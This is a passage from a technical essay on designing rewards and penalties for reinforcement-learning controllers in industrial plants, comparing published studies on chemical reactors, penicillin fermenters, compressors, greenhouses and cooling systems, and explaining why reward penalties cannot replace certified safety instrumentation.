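Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this reward "simply encourages inaction" because it contains only costs. They also warn that a reward based only on squared tracking error encourages *bang-bang* control, which switches an actuator from one extreme to the other, because it has no penalty for effort. The authors work for Liveline Technologies, which applies AI to manufacturing and funded the study.

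Their revised reward treats the load as a target for velocity:

−((p − v)/10)² − 0.005 × consumption − 0.005 × fatigue

Being 10 units off target is as bad as 200 units of consumption or fatigue.

The researchers ran each of three learning algorithms 50 times and tested every resulting policy on one 200-step run, with a load of 70 and a starting velocity of 50. The best TD3 policies reached the target smoothly, but others failed, including one that drove the velocity to 100. DDPG learned bang-bang control even with the revised reward, which has no term for changes in action.

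The best TD3 policy constantly pushed gain down and shift up as hard as it could. Gu and colleagues gave these two constant commands to a hybrid controller, in which an ordinary PID loop controls only the velocity:

| Controller | Total reward |
|---|---|
| PID, gain and shift left alone | −291.56 |
| PID with TD3's two commands | −203.46 |
| Best TD3 policy | −204.92 |

The hybrid matched the best learned policy without the risk of a failed training run. But the comparison doesn't show that finding the two commands required learning. Each command is at an end of its range, so testing the nine combinations of lowest, neutral and highest values would also have found them.

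### Whether the accusation is fair

A reward made only of costs favours stopping if stopping avoids the costs, as it did for the parked car. In the benchmark it doesn't. With a load of 70, a gain of 50 and zero velocity, the operating cost falls to about 14, but basic fatigue rises to 275. At least a third of that counts, with a weight of 3, so the reward is −289 or worse before any effect of shift. At the same load, the best method that Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017) tested in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* averaged −193. (Gu and colleagues leave out the weight of 3 when they write down the standard reward, which makes stopping look better than it is.)

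Controllers optimised for the standard reward weren't idle either. At a load of 100, the best one lowered velocity to about 38 and moved shift up and down in a 24-step cycle, though a weaker one held shift steady. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports that a simple policy of keeping the readings at a fixed point is decent but worse than an optimised one. At most, the evidence suggests that holding still in a good position is a tempting second-best strategy.

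The two teams set different tasks. Under the revised reward, running at a velocity of 38 with a load of 100 loses 38 points per step for missing a target that the original benchmark doesn't have. The hybrid controller would do badly on the original task. According to the benchmark's published equations, its constant commands drive gain to 0 and shift to 100 within nine steps. Zero gain sets off the fatigue runaway, and a shift of 100 eventually leads to the highest penalty. At a velocity of 70, the standard reward would be about −286 per step, roughly 50% worse than −193.

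Even under the revised reward, moving shift to 58 and leaving it there would have gained more than 25 points over the run. (A rough calculation from the same equations gives totals of about −290 for the plain PID controller and −180 for the hybrid, fairly close to the reported ones.)

The criticism would be fair for a pump that has to deliver a certain flow. If the reward penalizes only energy use and wear, and no constraint enforces the required flow, the policy will pump too little.

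### Two valves with the same tracking error

The warning about tracking error is better supported. Suppose a valve feeds a small tank, and the outflow at each step is the average of the valve's last two positions, in percent. The target outflow is 50. Holding the valve at 50 and switching it between 0 and 100 at every step both give zero tracking error, but the switching would soon wear out the valve.

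When the target changes, switching the valve back and forth even tracks it better than holding the valve steady. Suppose the valve is closed and the target jumps from 0 to 50. Opening the valve to 50 gives an outflow of only 25 on the first step. Opening it to 100 gives 50 immediately, but the valve then has to close completely on the next step to keep the average at 50, open fully again on the one after, and keep alternating indefinitely. This is the best policy if the reward depends only on tracking error.

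The benchmark's fatigue term wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it depends on the levels of velocity and gain and has no direct penalty for changing them. A penalty on changes in action does:

−(tracking error)² − λ × (change in valve position)²

With λ = 0.25, switching loses 0.25 × 100² = 2,500 points at every step, and holding still loses none. But a larger λ also slows the response. Without discounting, the best policy multiplies the valve's distance from 50 by (√λ − ½)/(√λ + ½) at each step:

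| λ | First four valve positions | Steps until outflow is within 5 of target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0, 100, 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 25, 38, 44, 47 | 4 |
| 20.25 | 10, 18, 24, 30 | 11 |

Between 0 and 0.25, the valve still overshoots, but the swings die away. An engineer who knows how quickly the outflow must recover can find the largest acceptable λ.

### Which changes to penalise

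*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) tests two alternatives to a squared penalty in a simulated office, where each fan has four settings from off to high. One penalises the size of each change, like the penalty on belt speed in the packaging line, and the other penalises log(1 + size). Going from off to high in one jump gives a logarithmic penalty of 1.39, while going up one setting at a time gives 2.08. The logarithm therefore favours single jumps, which suits equipment that wears with every switch. Squares favour small steps, so they are better for equipment that sudden jumps can damage.

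*Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) compares squared penalties on the first difference in action (the change from one step to the next), the second difference, and the third difference, called *jerk*. On a simulated running robot, the first-difference penalty reduced jerkiness by 59% and task reward by 6%, while the jerk penalty reduced jerkiness by 79% and task reward by 31%. In a simulated building, smoother control cut equipment switching by 60%.

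They recommend the jerk penalty, but they gave all three penalties the same weight of 0.1, which doesn't make them equally strong. For a command that alternates between −1 and 1, the squared first, second and third differences are 4, 16 and 64. The jerk penalty is 16 times as large as the first penalty, which may partly explain its smoother results. They also give the policy its last three actions as inputs, since its inputs would otherwise not show which action would count as a large change.

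The right weight may change after training, for instance when a worn part is due for replacement anyway. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (Weber, Swazinna and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty to the Industrial Benchmark for the variance of shift over the last ten steps. As with the force limit in FORGE, the policy receives the weight as an input, so an operator can adjust it after training. A higher weight made the shift cycles smaller, and the team saw no harm to the other measures.

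Filtering the commands also smooths them, but *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) warns that this significantly weakens the response to disturbances.

### Training on a helicopter rig

*The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Krau and colleagues, 2025) tests an action penalty on a small laboratory rig in which two motors tilt a beam up and down. Ten times a second, the policy sets a voltage between −24 and 24 to bring the beam to a target angle. The basic reward is minus the distance from that angle.

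The team first tried four changes to the problem in simulation:

- scaling the readings and the voltage to a range of about −1 to 1 (*normalisation*);
- changing the target at random, where the baseline repeated one fixed sequence;
- running very long episodes instead of 80-second ones;
- starting from random angles.

Each row below covers ten training runs of a million steps. The team aimed for an average error of 4° or less, and the third column averages only the runs that met this goal.

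| Setup | Runs reaching 4° | Steps needed | Final error | Average voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 6.88° | 2.81 |
| Random targets only | 1 | 940,000 | 6.37° | 2.84 |
| Long episodes only | 3 | 887,000 | 5.47° | 3.15 |
| Random starts only | 4 | 873,000 | 4.80° | 3.37 |
| Normalisation only | 10 | 63,000 | 2.91° | 8.78 |
| All four | 10 | 40,000 | 3.05° | 21.47 |
| All four, with action penalty | 10 | 26,000 | 3.08° | 4.29 |

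Normalisation helped by far the most, mainly because it scaled the voltage. A learner that begins by trying actions of around ±1 barely moves a motor that needs several volts, but after scaling, the same actions cover the whole voltage range.

The first six rows use tracking error alone as the reward. The baseline policy did "almost nothing", in the team's words, while the policy with all four changes came close to bang-bang control. An engineer who sees an idle machine should therefore check the scale of the actions before blaming the reward or a large failure penalty.

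The action penalty, which encourages smoother control, is 0.25 times the standard deviation of the scaled voltage over one second. On this rig, it cut the average voltage by 80% with no clear change in tracking error. The penalty wasn't especially weak. If the reward measures angles in radians, as the formulas suggest, constantly switching between −24 and 24 volts is penalized as much as being 14° off target.

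The team then trained a policy with the penalty from scratch on the real rig. It reached the 4° goal after 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours, with an error of 3.58° and an average of 3.85 volts. The team did only one run, measured voltage rather than wear, and didn't try the policy without the penalty on the real motors.

### An idle generator and a busy storage tank

Inaction and constant switching can occur in the same plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired generating units that produce heat and electricity. The reward combines monetary operating costs with weighted penalties for wrong temperatures, switching equipment on and running the generating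 units too briefly. An action mask also keeps each generating unit on for at least three hours.

The policy never used the second generating unit, and it frequently switched the store between charging and discharging. This kept temperatures steadier but didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. The paper attributes this behavior to a lack of forecasts, the reward weights, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later savings.

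In simulation, operating costs were 18% lower under the policy than under the existing rules, but the generating units ran for an average of only 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 under the rules. In three-day trials on the real plant, the running times were nearly equal, at 10.8 and 11.2 hours, but the policy's costs were 4% higher. The supply temperature also fell short of its target by 3.5 °C under the policy, compared with 1.1 °C under the rules.

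The store switches frequently, which could wear out its valves and pumps. The study's wear measure would miss this because it includes only the running times of the generating units. The three-hour mask doesn't cover the store either.

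## Chemical reactors and other process plants

A chemical reactor can overheat within a few steps, whereas wear builds up over thousands. Many reactions release heat, and heat speeds them up. If the cooling doesn't remove heat fast enough, the temperature and reaction rate keep raising each other in a *thermal runaway*, which can burst the vessel.

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a one-cubic-metre tank in which a chemical called an initiator starts a reaction that makes polymer. Plants often switch such a reactor from one grade of polymer to another, and much of what it makes during the switch is waste. Every 30 minutes, the policy adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. Its three tasks are to take the reactor from 100 kg/m³ of polymer at 350 K (77 °C) to 90 kg/m³ at 355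 K, to make the reverse change, and to start from zero polymer.

The reward at each step is

- −1,000 if e_T < −50
- otherwise, the fall in total error since the last step, plus a bonus near the target

Here e_T is the temperature error in kelvin. The total error is the sum of the absolute values of e_T and the polymer error in kg/m³, so a 1 K error counts as much as a 1 kg/m³ error. The bonus applies only within 1 K and 2 kg/m³ of the targets, and rises to 10 when both errors are zero.

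### A temperature limit with an unclear sign

Durkin and colleagues say the −1,000 penalty applies when the reactor temperature falls below −50 °C, which they call a thermal runaway. A runaway makes a reactor hotter, so this description can't be right. The formula also uses the temperature error, not the temperature, and the paper does not define the error's sign.

If the error is the target minus the measurement, an error of −50 means the reactor is 50 K too hot. With a target of 350 K, the penalty then starts at 400 K, so it at least applies to errors in the right direction.

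If the error is the measurement minus the target, the penalty applies only when the reactor is at least 50 K too cold, which would never happen. The reactor would have to cool to 300 K or less (305 K for the higher target). The feed enters at 350 K and the coolant can't go below 300 K, so with the paper's flow and cooling figures, the reactor settles at about 308 K under full cooling, even without heat from the reaction.

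The code therefore probably uses the target minus the measurement. Even so, the penalty comes late, because the same paper reports that a runaway starts at about 365 K. By 400 K the policy has lost control of the reactor. A threshold slightly below 365 K would be more useful, and it should be a fixed temperature, because the temperature at which a runaway starts does not move with the target.

An engineer can catch this kind of mistake in a few minutes by fully opening the initiator feed in the simulator, setting the coolant to its highest temperature, and checking when the −1,000 penalty appears.

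### What the rest of the reward pays for

Rewarding a fall in error can't make the policy go in circles like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, because the same term penalises every rise. It is almost potential-based shaping, with minus the total error as the potential, except that the formula leaves out the discount factor γ. Durkin and colleagues trained with γ = 0.9. If E is the total error before a step and E' the total error after it, the reward for the fall in error is

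E − E' = (E − 0.9E') − 0.1E'

The term in brackets is proper potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy. The remaining −0.1E' is an ordinary penalty on the error at every step. At the beginning of a startup, when the polymer concentration is 100 kg/m³ below target, this penalty is about −10 per step.

Omitting γ is useful here. With γ, the error term would only guide learning, and the reward would provide no lasting incentive to reduce an error outside the narrow bonus zone.

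The effective size of the runaway penalty also depends on γ. Staying exactly on target forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so an immediate penalty of 1,000 is ten times the most the policy could gain. The penalty for a runaway 22 steps (11 hours) away is discounted to slightly less than 100.

### Learning from plant records

The policy learned from records of other controllers rather than by experimenting on the simulated reactor. This approach, called *offline reinforcement learning*, suits plants that have years of data but can't allow trial and error. For each task, the team recorded 100 runs under PI controllers (PID without the rate-of-change term) with randomly chosen settings. Cautious settings failed to reach the target within the 100-hour run, and aggressive ones risked a runaway.

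The −1,000 failure penalty affects an offline learner only if the plant's records contain a runaway. A well-run plant may have none, and then even a much larger penalty would have no effect on a policy trained on its records.

Durkin and colleagues compared two ways of learning from the records. Plain imitation copies the recorded actions and ignores the reward. *Implicit Q-learning* estimates the value of the recorded actions and imitates the better ones more strongly. It does not estimate the value of actions absent from the records, because such estimates are often far too high.

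### A correction that reduces error

The team then added a step between the policy and the reactor. A second neural network predicts a cost, which is simply the total error, from the reactor's state and the proposed action. Its structure guarantees that the predicted cost is *convex* in the action, meaning that it forms a bowl with no false low points. The program moves each action a little way down the slope:

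corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the cost

Suppose the policy's action would warm the coolant by 1 K, the predicted cost rises by 0.8 per kelvin at that point, and the step size is 0.5. The corrected action warms the coolant by 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 K.

An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but the convex network led to steadier control. The two often differed on whether to warm or cool the reactor. A model can fit the records well by using mostly the reactor's state and still predict the effect of an action poorly.

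These are the average scores, on a scale where 0 is the worst PI run in the records and 100 is the best:

| Controller | Startup | Change to 355 K | Change to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the records | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

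The correction greatly improved the weak policy but barely changed the strong one. During startup, it slightly lowered the strong policy's average score but raised its worst run's score from 72.7 to 81.1.

Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer, but its cost contains no temperature limit. If the reactor is short of polymer, a higher initiator feed may well give the lowest predicted cost, but it also produces more heat. The corrected imitation policy did overshoot more than the uncorrected one, although it stayed within safe temperatures. Adding limits on temperature, pressure or flow to the cost, which the team notes is possible, would bring the correction closer to a safety layer.

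The scores also don't show whether the plant needs a learned policy. No policy's average score reaches 100, so the best of the 100 randomly tuned PI runs beat every policy's average. That run may have been partly lucky with the simulated noise, but an engineer would still try its settings before a learned policy.

*Model predictive control* (MPC), a stronger rival, uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Durkin and colleagues cite a polyethylene producer that cut its grade-change times by 25–50% with MPC and real-time optimisation, but they did not test MPC on their reactor.

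### Penalties next to money

The reactor's −1,000 has no unit, which makes it hard to judge. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) start from a cost in euros instead. Their policy runs three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. The reward is

−(electricity cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

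The pressure penalty is α × max(0, p/p_ref − 1), where p is the tank pressure, p_ref the desired pressure and α a weight.

Because one term is in euros, the others can be read in euros too. At €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, running all three compressors at full power for a five-second step costs 2.5 cents. If α is 1, a pressure 1% too high adds a penalty of 1 cent per step, or €7.20 an hour. A plant engineer could judge whether that penalty is reasonable. But Bezold and colleagues chose their weights by trial runs. Moderate changes to the weights shifted the balance between energy, pressure and switching without changing the overall strategy.

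The switching penalty applies only when the fixed-speed compressor starts and stops more often than its manufacturer permits. This suits equipment with a known limit better than penalising every switch.

The printed pressure formula penalises only pressure that is too high, so a controller trained on it would do best by switching off all three compressors and letting the tank empty, which earns the maximum reward of zero. The trained policy instead raises output when pressure falls, so the program probably contains a penalty for low pressure that the formula omits.

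On one day of recorded factory demand, the simulated policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller, mainly by holding a lower pressure. The team did not evaluate other days or run the policy in the factory.

In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026), Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues set the reward to the value of the tomatoes grown, minus the cost of heat, electricity and carbon dioxide, minus penalties when the air leaves its permitted range. Damp air spreads plant disease, which the simulator doesn't model, so a policy trained without the penalties would not learn to avoid it.

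Van Laatum and colleagues chose penalties large enough to discourage violations but "of the same order of magnitude" as the economic reward. In euros per square metre, the penalties for each hour outside the range are

- €0.06 for each degree above 25 °C or below 10 °C
- €0.0084 for each percentage point of humidity above 90%
- €0.06 for each 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide outside 400–1,600

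The tomatoes grown in a day were worth about €0.22 per square metre, so less than four hours at 26 °C cancels the day's income. An hour at 91% humidity cancels roughly an average hour's income.

Keeping the terms at a similar size helps training because neither dominates, but it doesn't establish how much a damp night costs the grower. That cost depends on how likely an outbreak is and how much of the crop it would destroy. If one night at 95% humidity carried a 1% risk of losing €30 of tomatoes per square metre, the penalty should be €0.30 per square metre. The chosen rate happens to give a fairly close figure of €0.42 for ten hours.

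The learned policy still broke the limits at times. The team combined it with MPC that planned one hour ahead, and at each step applied the first action of the better-scoring plan. On 25 days of weather not used in training, the combination had 48% lower humidity penalties and 27% lower heating costs than the policy alone. Some violations were unavoidable because the greenhouse has no active cooling and overheats on hot days. These results come from one-day simulations with perfect weather forecasts and a single trained policy of each kind.

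### Rewarding concentration to increase yield

The goal of a penicillin plant is to maximize yield, the number of kilograms produced from each batch. In *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, Simethy, Bauer and colleagues got slightly better yields by rewarding concentration than by rewarding yield itself. They used a detailed simulator of an industrial fermenter. Once an hour during the last 160 hours of a 230-hour batch, the policy sets the flows of sugar, oil, water and air, the vessel pressure and the target level of one ingredient.

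Their learning method limits how much information the policy can take from its sensors, measured in bits. They tried three limits with each reward:

| Reward | Yield at 1 bit | At 10 bits | At 15 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin yield | 4,796 kg | 4,940 kg | 3,718 kg |
| Penicillin concentration | 4,820 kg | 4,961 kg | 4,657 kg |

The difference is about 0.5% at 1 and 10 bits, which could easily be chance, and 25% at 15 bits. Simethy and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the two signals. When the vessel is nearly full, the plant drains some of the broth. This makes the yield signal dip but leaves the concentration unchanged, so the concentration gives the learner a smoother reward.

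The dips suggest that the yield reward counted only the penicillin still in the vessel. The team defines total yield to include the penicillin in the drained broth, so a running total would not fall when the vessel drains. Including the drained penicillin in the reward might have helped as much as switching to concentration.

Concentration is a good proxy for the amount of penicillin produced only while the volume stays about the same. A policy could raise it by adding less water, which would thicken the broth without producing more penicillin. Simethy and colleagues don't report this happening, but they keep viscosity within limits. If any measurement leaves its permitted range, the batch ends with a reward of −10,000 times the size of the violation. The normal hourly reward is 1,000 times the concentration, so an hour at 20 grams per litre gives a reward of 20,000, while a violation of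 0.1 units subtracts only 1,000. The main deterrent is losing the rewards from the remaining hours, so it weakens towards the end of the batch.

In one test with different starting conditions, the 10-bit policy broke the viscosity limit when it acted every hour but finished the batch when it acted every two hours. The vessel could drain only when the policy acted, so the broth stayed in longer and the effects of each action had more time to appear. Changing the weight on viscosity might have helped less than lengthening the step did.

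### Learning the reward from an expert's choices

Operators often know which of two runs they prefer without being able to write a formula for that preference. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) used such choices to train a controller for a simpler simulated penicillin reactor, in which only the nutrient feed can be adjusted. A higher concentration of microorganisms (biomass) produces penicillin faster, but above 3.7 the microorganisms may run short of oxygen.

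The team began with a neural network that imitated MPC imperfectly. A process expert then compared pairs of ten-minute snippets from different runs. Once the expert's habits were clear, the team turned some of them into rules that labelled pairs automatically, such as preferring a snippet that stayed within the biomass limit to one that broke it. The expert decided the harder cases, such as whether more penicillin now was better than more biomass for later. This gave 2,133 preferences.

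As in Christiano and colleagues' method, a network learns a reward that explains the choices. If the rewards in two snippets add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the expert prefers the first is

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

Gerold and colleagues compared this learned reward with a written one, which pays for penicillin and penalises changes in the feed and violations of the limit. A hybrid added a learned correction to the written reward. They trained 25 controllers with each and reported the best three, scored on penicillin minus the penalty for feed changes:

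| Reward | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 106.8 | 106.5 | 103.5 |
| Written | 108.9 | 105.8 | 104.2 |
| Hybrid | 110.1 | 104.3 | 100.9 |

The starting controller scored 96.4 and full MPC 116.2. None of the nine controllers broke the biomass limit in 100 test runs. The hybrid produced the best single controller, but its three controllers had the lowest average score, so these results don't show that adding preferences to a written reward helps.

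The expert's preferences did help in one way, by penalising overfeeding. Too much nutrient slows the microorganisms' growth, but some controllers settled into overfeeding because the written reward has no term for it.

The length of the snippets affected how well the learned reward captured the limit. The expert chooses between whole snippets, so if the biomass crosses the limit in the last minute of a ten-minute snippet, the nine good minutes before it also look bad. With five-minute snippets, the reward fell clearly at the limit, but the controllers made less penicillin. With 20-minute snippets, the expert could see the later benefit of extra biomass, and two of the best three controllers broke the limit. With a mixture of 5-, 10- and 20-minute snippets, the best three controllers all scored about 108 and none broke the limit.

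The team also tried adjusting the controller directly from the preferences, without learning a reward. The best resulting controller scored 112.2 but exceeded the biomass limit in 1,857 of 15,000 steps, though only by about 0.4% of the limit on average. The best runs in the data stayed close to the limit, and a slightly inaccurate copy of them settled just above it. Labelling snippets against a limit of 3.6 instead of 3.7 might have left enough room for such errors while producing somewhat less penicillin.

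### A penalty that adjusts itself

Gerold and colleagues' written reward multiplies each violation by 20, a weight they fixed in advance. Constrained learning methods can find such a weight during training. The engineer states a budget for the cost, as in the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, and the program trains the policy on

reward − λ × cost

The *multiplier* λ (lambda) is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the program compares the average cost per episode, C, with the budget d, and updates the price:

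new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The step size η controls how fast the price moves. It rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose a reactor may spend an average of 2 minutes per batch above a temperature limit, λ starts at 1, and η is 0.5. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Minutes above the limit per batch | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 × (6 − 2) = +2 | 3 |
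| 2 | 3 | 0.5 × (3 − 2) = +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5 | 3 |

In the first round, an extra minute of running hot was worthwhile if it brought more than 1 point of reward. In the second, it had to bring more than 3, so the policy ran hot less often. After the third round, the penalty per minute fell again because the policy had some budget left.

If λ settles, its final value is roughly how much the reward would rise for each unit the limit is loosened. At λ = 3, allowing one more minute per batch would raise the reward by about 3 points. A plant manager can compare that gain with the price of better cooling.

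The method must let the policy exceed the budget to find the penalty weight λ. Over the three rounds, the average batch spent 10 minutes above the limit in total, compared with a budget of 6. On a real reactor, the batch would be overheating during those minutes. The program raises λ only after it has measured violations, and the policy then needs time to respond. When λ falls, the policy may overshoot again, so λ and the time above the limit can oscillate for a long time.

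If the budget is zero, λ can never fall, because the cost can't be negative. A single false alarm from a sensor raises λ permanently, and after enough false alarms the policy may stop running the reactor at all.

Even after training, the budget limits only the average. Bloor and colleagues describe one alternative, in which a learned policy sets an economical schedule and a lower-level MPC carries it out while enforcing the limits.

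### A learned controller in a working plant

All the results described so far come from simulations. The best-known example in a real chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which ENEOS Materials uses to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, explains that the column runs continuously, so changes in temperature, feed and heat affect both quality and energy use.

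Operators used to control two of the plant's valves by hand. They had to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible before adding steam, while the weather kept changing the balance. Neither PID loops nor its more advanced automatic control had managed this.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a learning algorithm in 2018 that needs relatively few trials, according to Yokogawa (2022). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced it in three steps:

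1. The policy learned on a simulator of the plant.
2. It suggested valve settings, and operators entered them by hand. The team refined the policy using the plant's data and the operators' knowledge.
3. After safety preparations, the policy controlled the valves directly.

The second step is a test that other plants could copy with little effort. It exposes the policy to real sensors and disturbances, and a person sees every action before it reaches a valve.

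The system first had direct control for 35 days in January and February 2022, then for about a year after a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system eliminated off-specification product, coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did.

This is much better evidence of durability than any simulation, but it comes from the seller and the customer, and it lacks a comparison with a newly designed conventional controller. It is also unclear whether the model was replaced after maintenance. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during maintenance, and presents this as a sign of robustness, while the later account describes a new, more stable version that started up after the shutdown in April 2022. The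 two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

The 2023 announcement doesn't give the reward function, although in it Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calls the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and credits the use of process-control knowledge in its design. Staff at the plant mention only that the policy keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like 2%.

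The policy sometimes moved the valves in ways the operators had never considered. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the policy. Staff say they weren't worried about handing over control, because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they could always switch back to the ordinary control system.

### Why a penalty is not a safety function

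A reward cannot replace the safety instrumentation at Yokkaichi. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, a *safety instrumented function* consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final device such as a valve, which together bring the process to a safe state when it reaches a limit. Engineers grade each function by how often it may fail when needed. The range is between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100 at safety integrity level 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at level 2.

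A reward penalty has no such grade. It changes the policy only during training, so if the trained policy opens the wrong valve at 364 K, a penalty of −1,000 can't stop it. The policy and the penalty also usually depend on the same sensor. If a thermometer sticks at 350 K while the reactor overheats, neither the policy nor the program that calculates the reward can detect the overheating, but a separate safety function with its own thermometer can still act.

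Testing can't easily show how well a policy handles dangerous situations. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 of them, engineers would need to test it in about 300 without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. The tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, which plant records and simulators cover worst.

Under IEC 61511, engineers may not count on an ordinary control system to reduce a risk more than tenfold unless the system meets the standard's own requirements. A learned policy that adjusts valves or setpoints counts as an ordinary control system.

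ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The Yokkaichi column uses the third, which is the easiest to justify because the safety case doesn't depend on understanding the policy.

The risk of a runaway depends on how often the policy drives the reactor to the limit that trips the interlock. Suppose the interlock fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller reaches the limit once in ten years, a runaway gets past the interlock about once in 10,000 years. If a learned policy saves energy by running close to the limit and trips the interlock every month, a runaway gets past it about once in 83 years, even though the interlock and its grade are unchanged.

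To discourage interlock trips, the reward should penalize each one by the cost of the lost output and the restart, as it would for a jam on a packing line. Engineers should then count the trips in simulation and during any period when operators enter the policy's settings by hand, and compare their rate with the rate assumed in the safety calculation.

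## Cooling plants that keep limits out of the reward

Safety instruments protect a plant only from its worst failures. The controller still has to respect many everyday limits, such as a maximum water temperature, and a designer who puts these limits into the reward must decide how heavily to penalize each violation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials on two commercial cooling plants in which the reward covered only energy use. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane, which supplies building-control systems.

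One plant cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other cools a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each plant circulates cold water, which absorbs heat from the air in the buildings. Refrigeration machines (*chillers*) then cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Before the trials, hand-written rules determined which machines ran and at what setpoints.

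Every five minutes, the policy reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 values, such as the chillers' temperature setpoints and the number of pumps to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

The policy also has to respect 83 limits. Of these, 59 apply to the actions, and a program can check them before it sends anything to the plant. The other 24 apply to measurements such as the supply water temperature, which also depend on the weather and on how the plant responds.

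The team could have penalized violations of the 24 measurement limits, since small ones were acceptable, but it "found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values". It also couldn't guarantee that future measurements would stay within a strict limit. As a compromise, it used a method that keeps the plant within the limits as long as the method's predictions are correct.

### Choosing an action every five minutes

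The method is adapted from one that Google used in its data centres. There, as DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes, the system first made recommendations that people carried out, and later controlled the cooling directly. The version for commercial buildings works like this:

1. Every day, a program retrains ten neural networks on data from the plant. Given the current measurements and a proposed action, each network predicts the average power use over the next 15 minutes. It also predicts the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited quantities will reach.
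2. Every five minutes, the program generates about 100,000 candidate actions that respect the 59 action limits. Most are small changes from the previous action.
3. For each candidate, it calculates the mean of the ten predictions and their standard deviation, which shows how much the networks disagree.
4. It discards a candidate if the mean plus one standard deviation is above an upper limit. Lower limits work the same way in reverse.
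5. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding one standard deviation. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it instead tries a promising candidate whose energy use is uncertain, so that the networks can learn from the result.

For example, suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and only four candidates are available:

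| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | With margin | Predicted power (kW) | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.0 ± 0.4 | 43.4 | 520 ± 10 | 530 |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 490 ± 15 | 505 |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.3 | 44.8 | 480 ± 40 | 520 |
| D | 44.8 ± 0.6 | 45.4 | 460 ± 10 | 470 |

The program discards D, although its mean prediction is within the limit. Of the other three, C has the lowest mean predicted power, but the networks' predictions for it vary widely. The program normally adds the standard deviation to the predicted power, so it picks B. When it explores, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, which makes C the most likely choice.

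A penalty would have required someone to decide how bad it is to exceed 45 °F. If the errors are normally distributed, D has about a 37% chance of exceeding the limit and B about 5%. D would use 30 kW less than B for 15 minutes, saving 7.5 kWh. B is the better choice if one violation is worse than using an extra 24 kWh, which costs about $2.40 at $0.10 per kWh. A facility manager might find it easier to answer "Would you pay $2.40 to avoid this?" than to name a penalty per degree, but would have to answer a similar question for each of the 24 limits.

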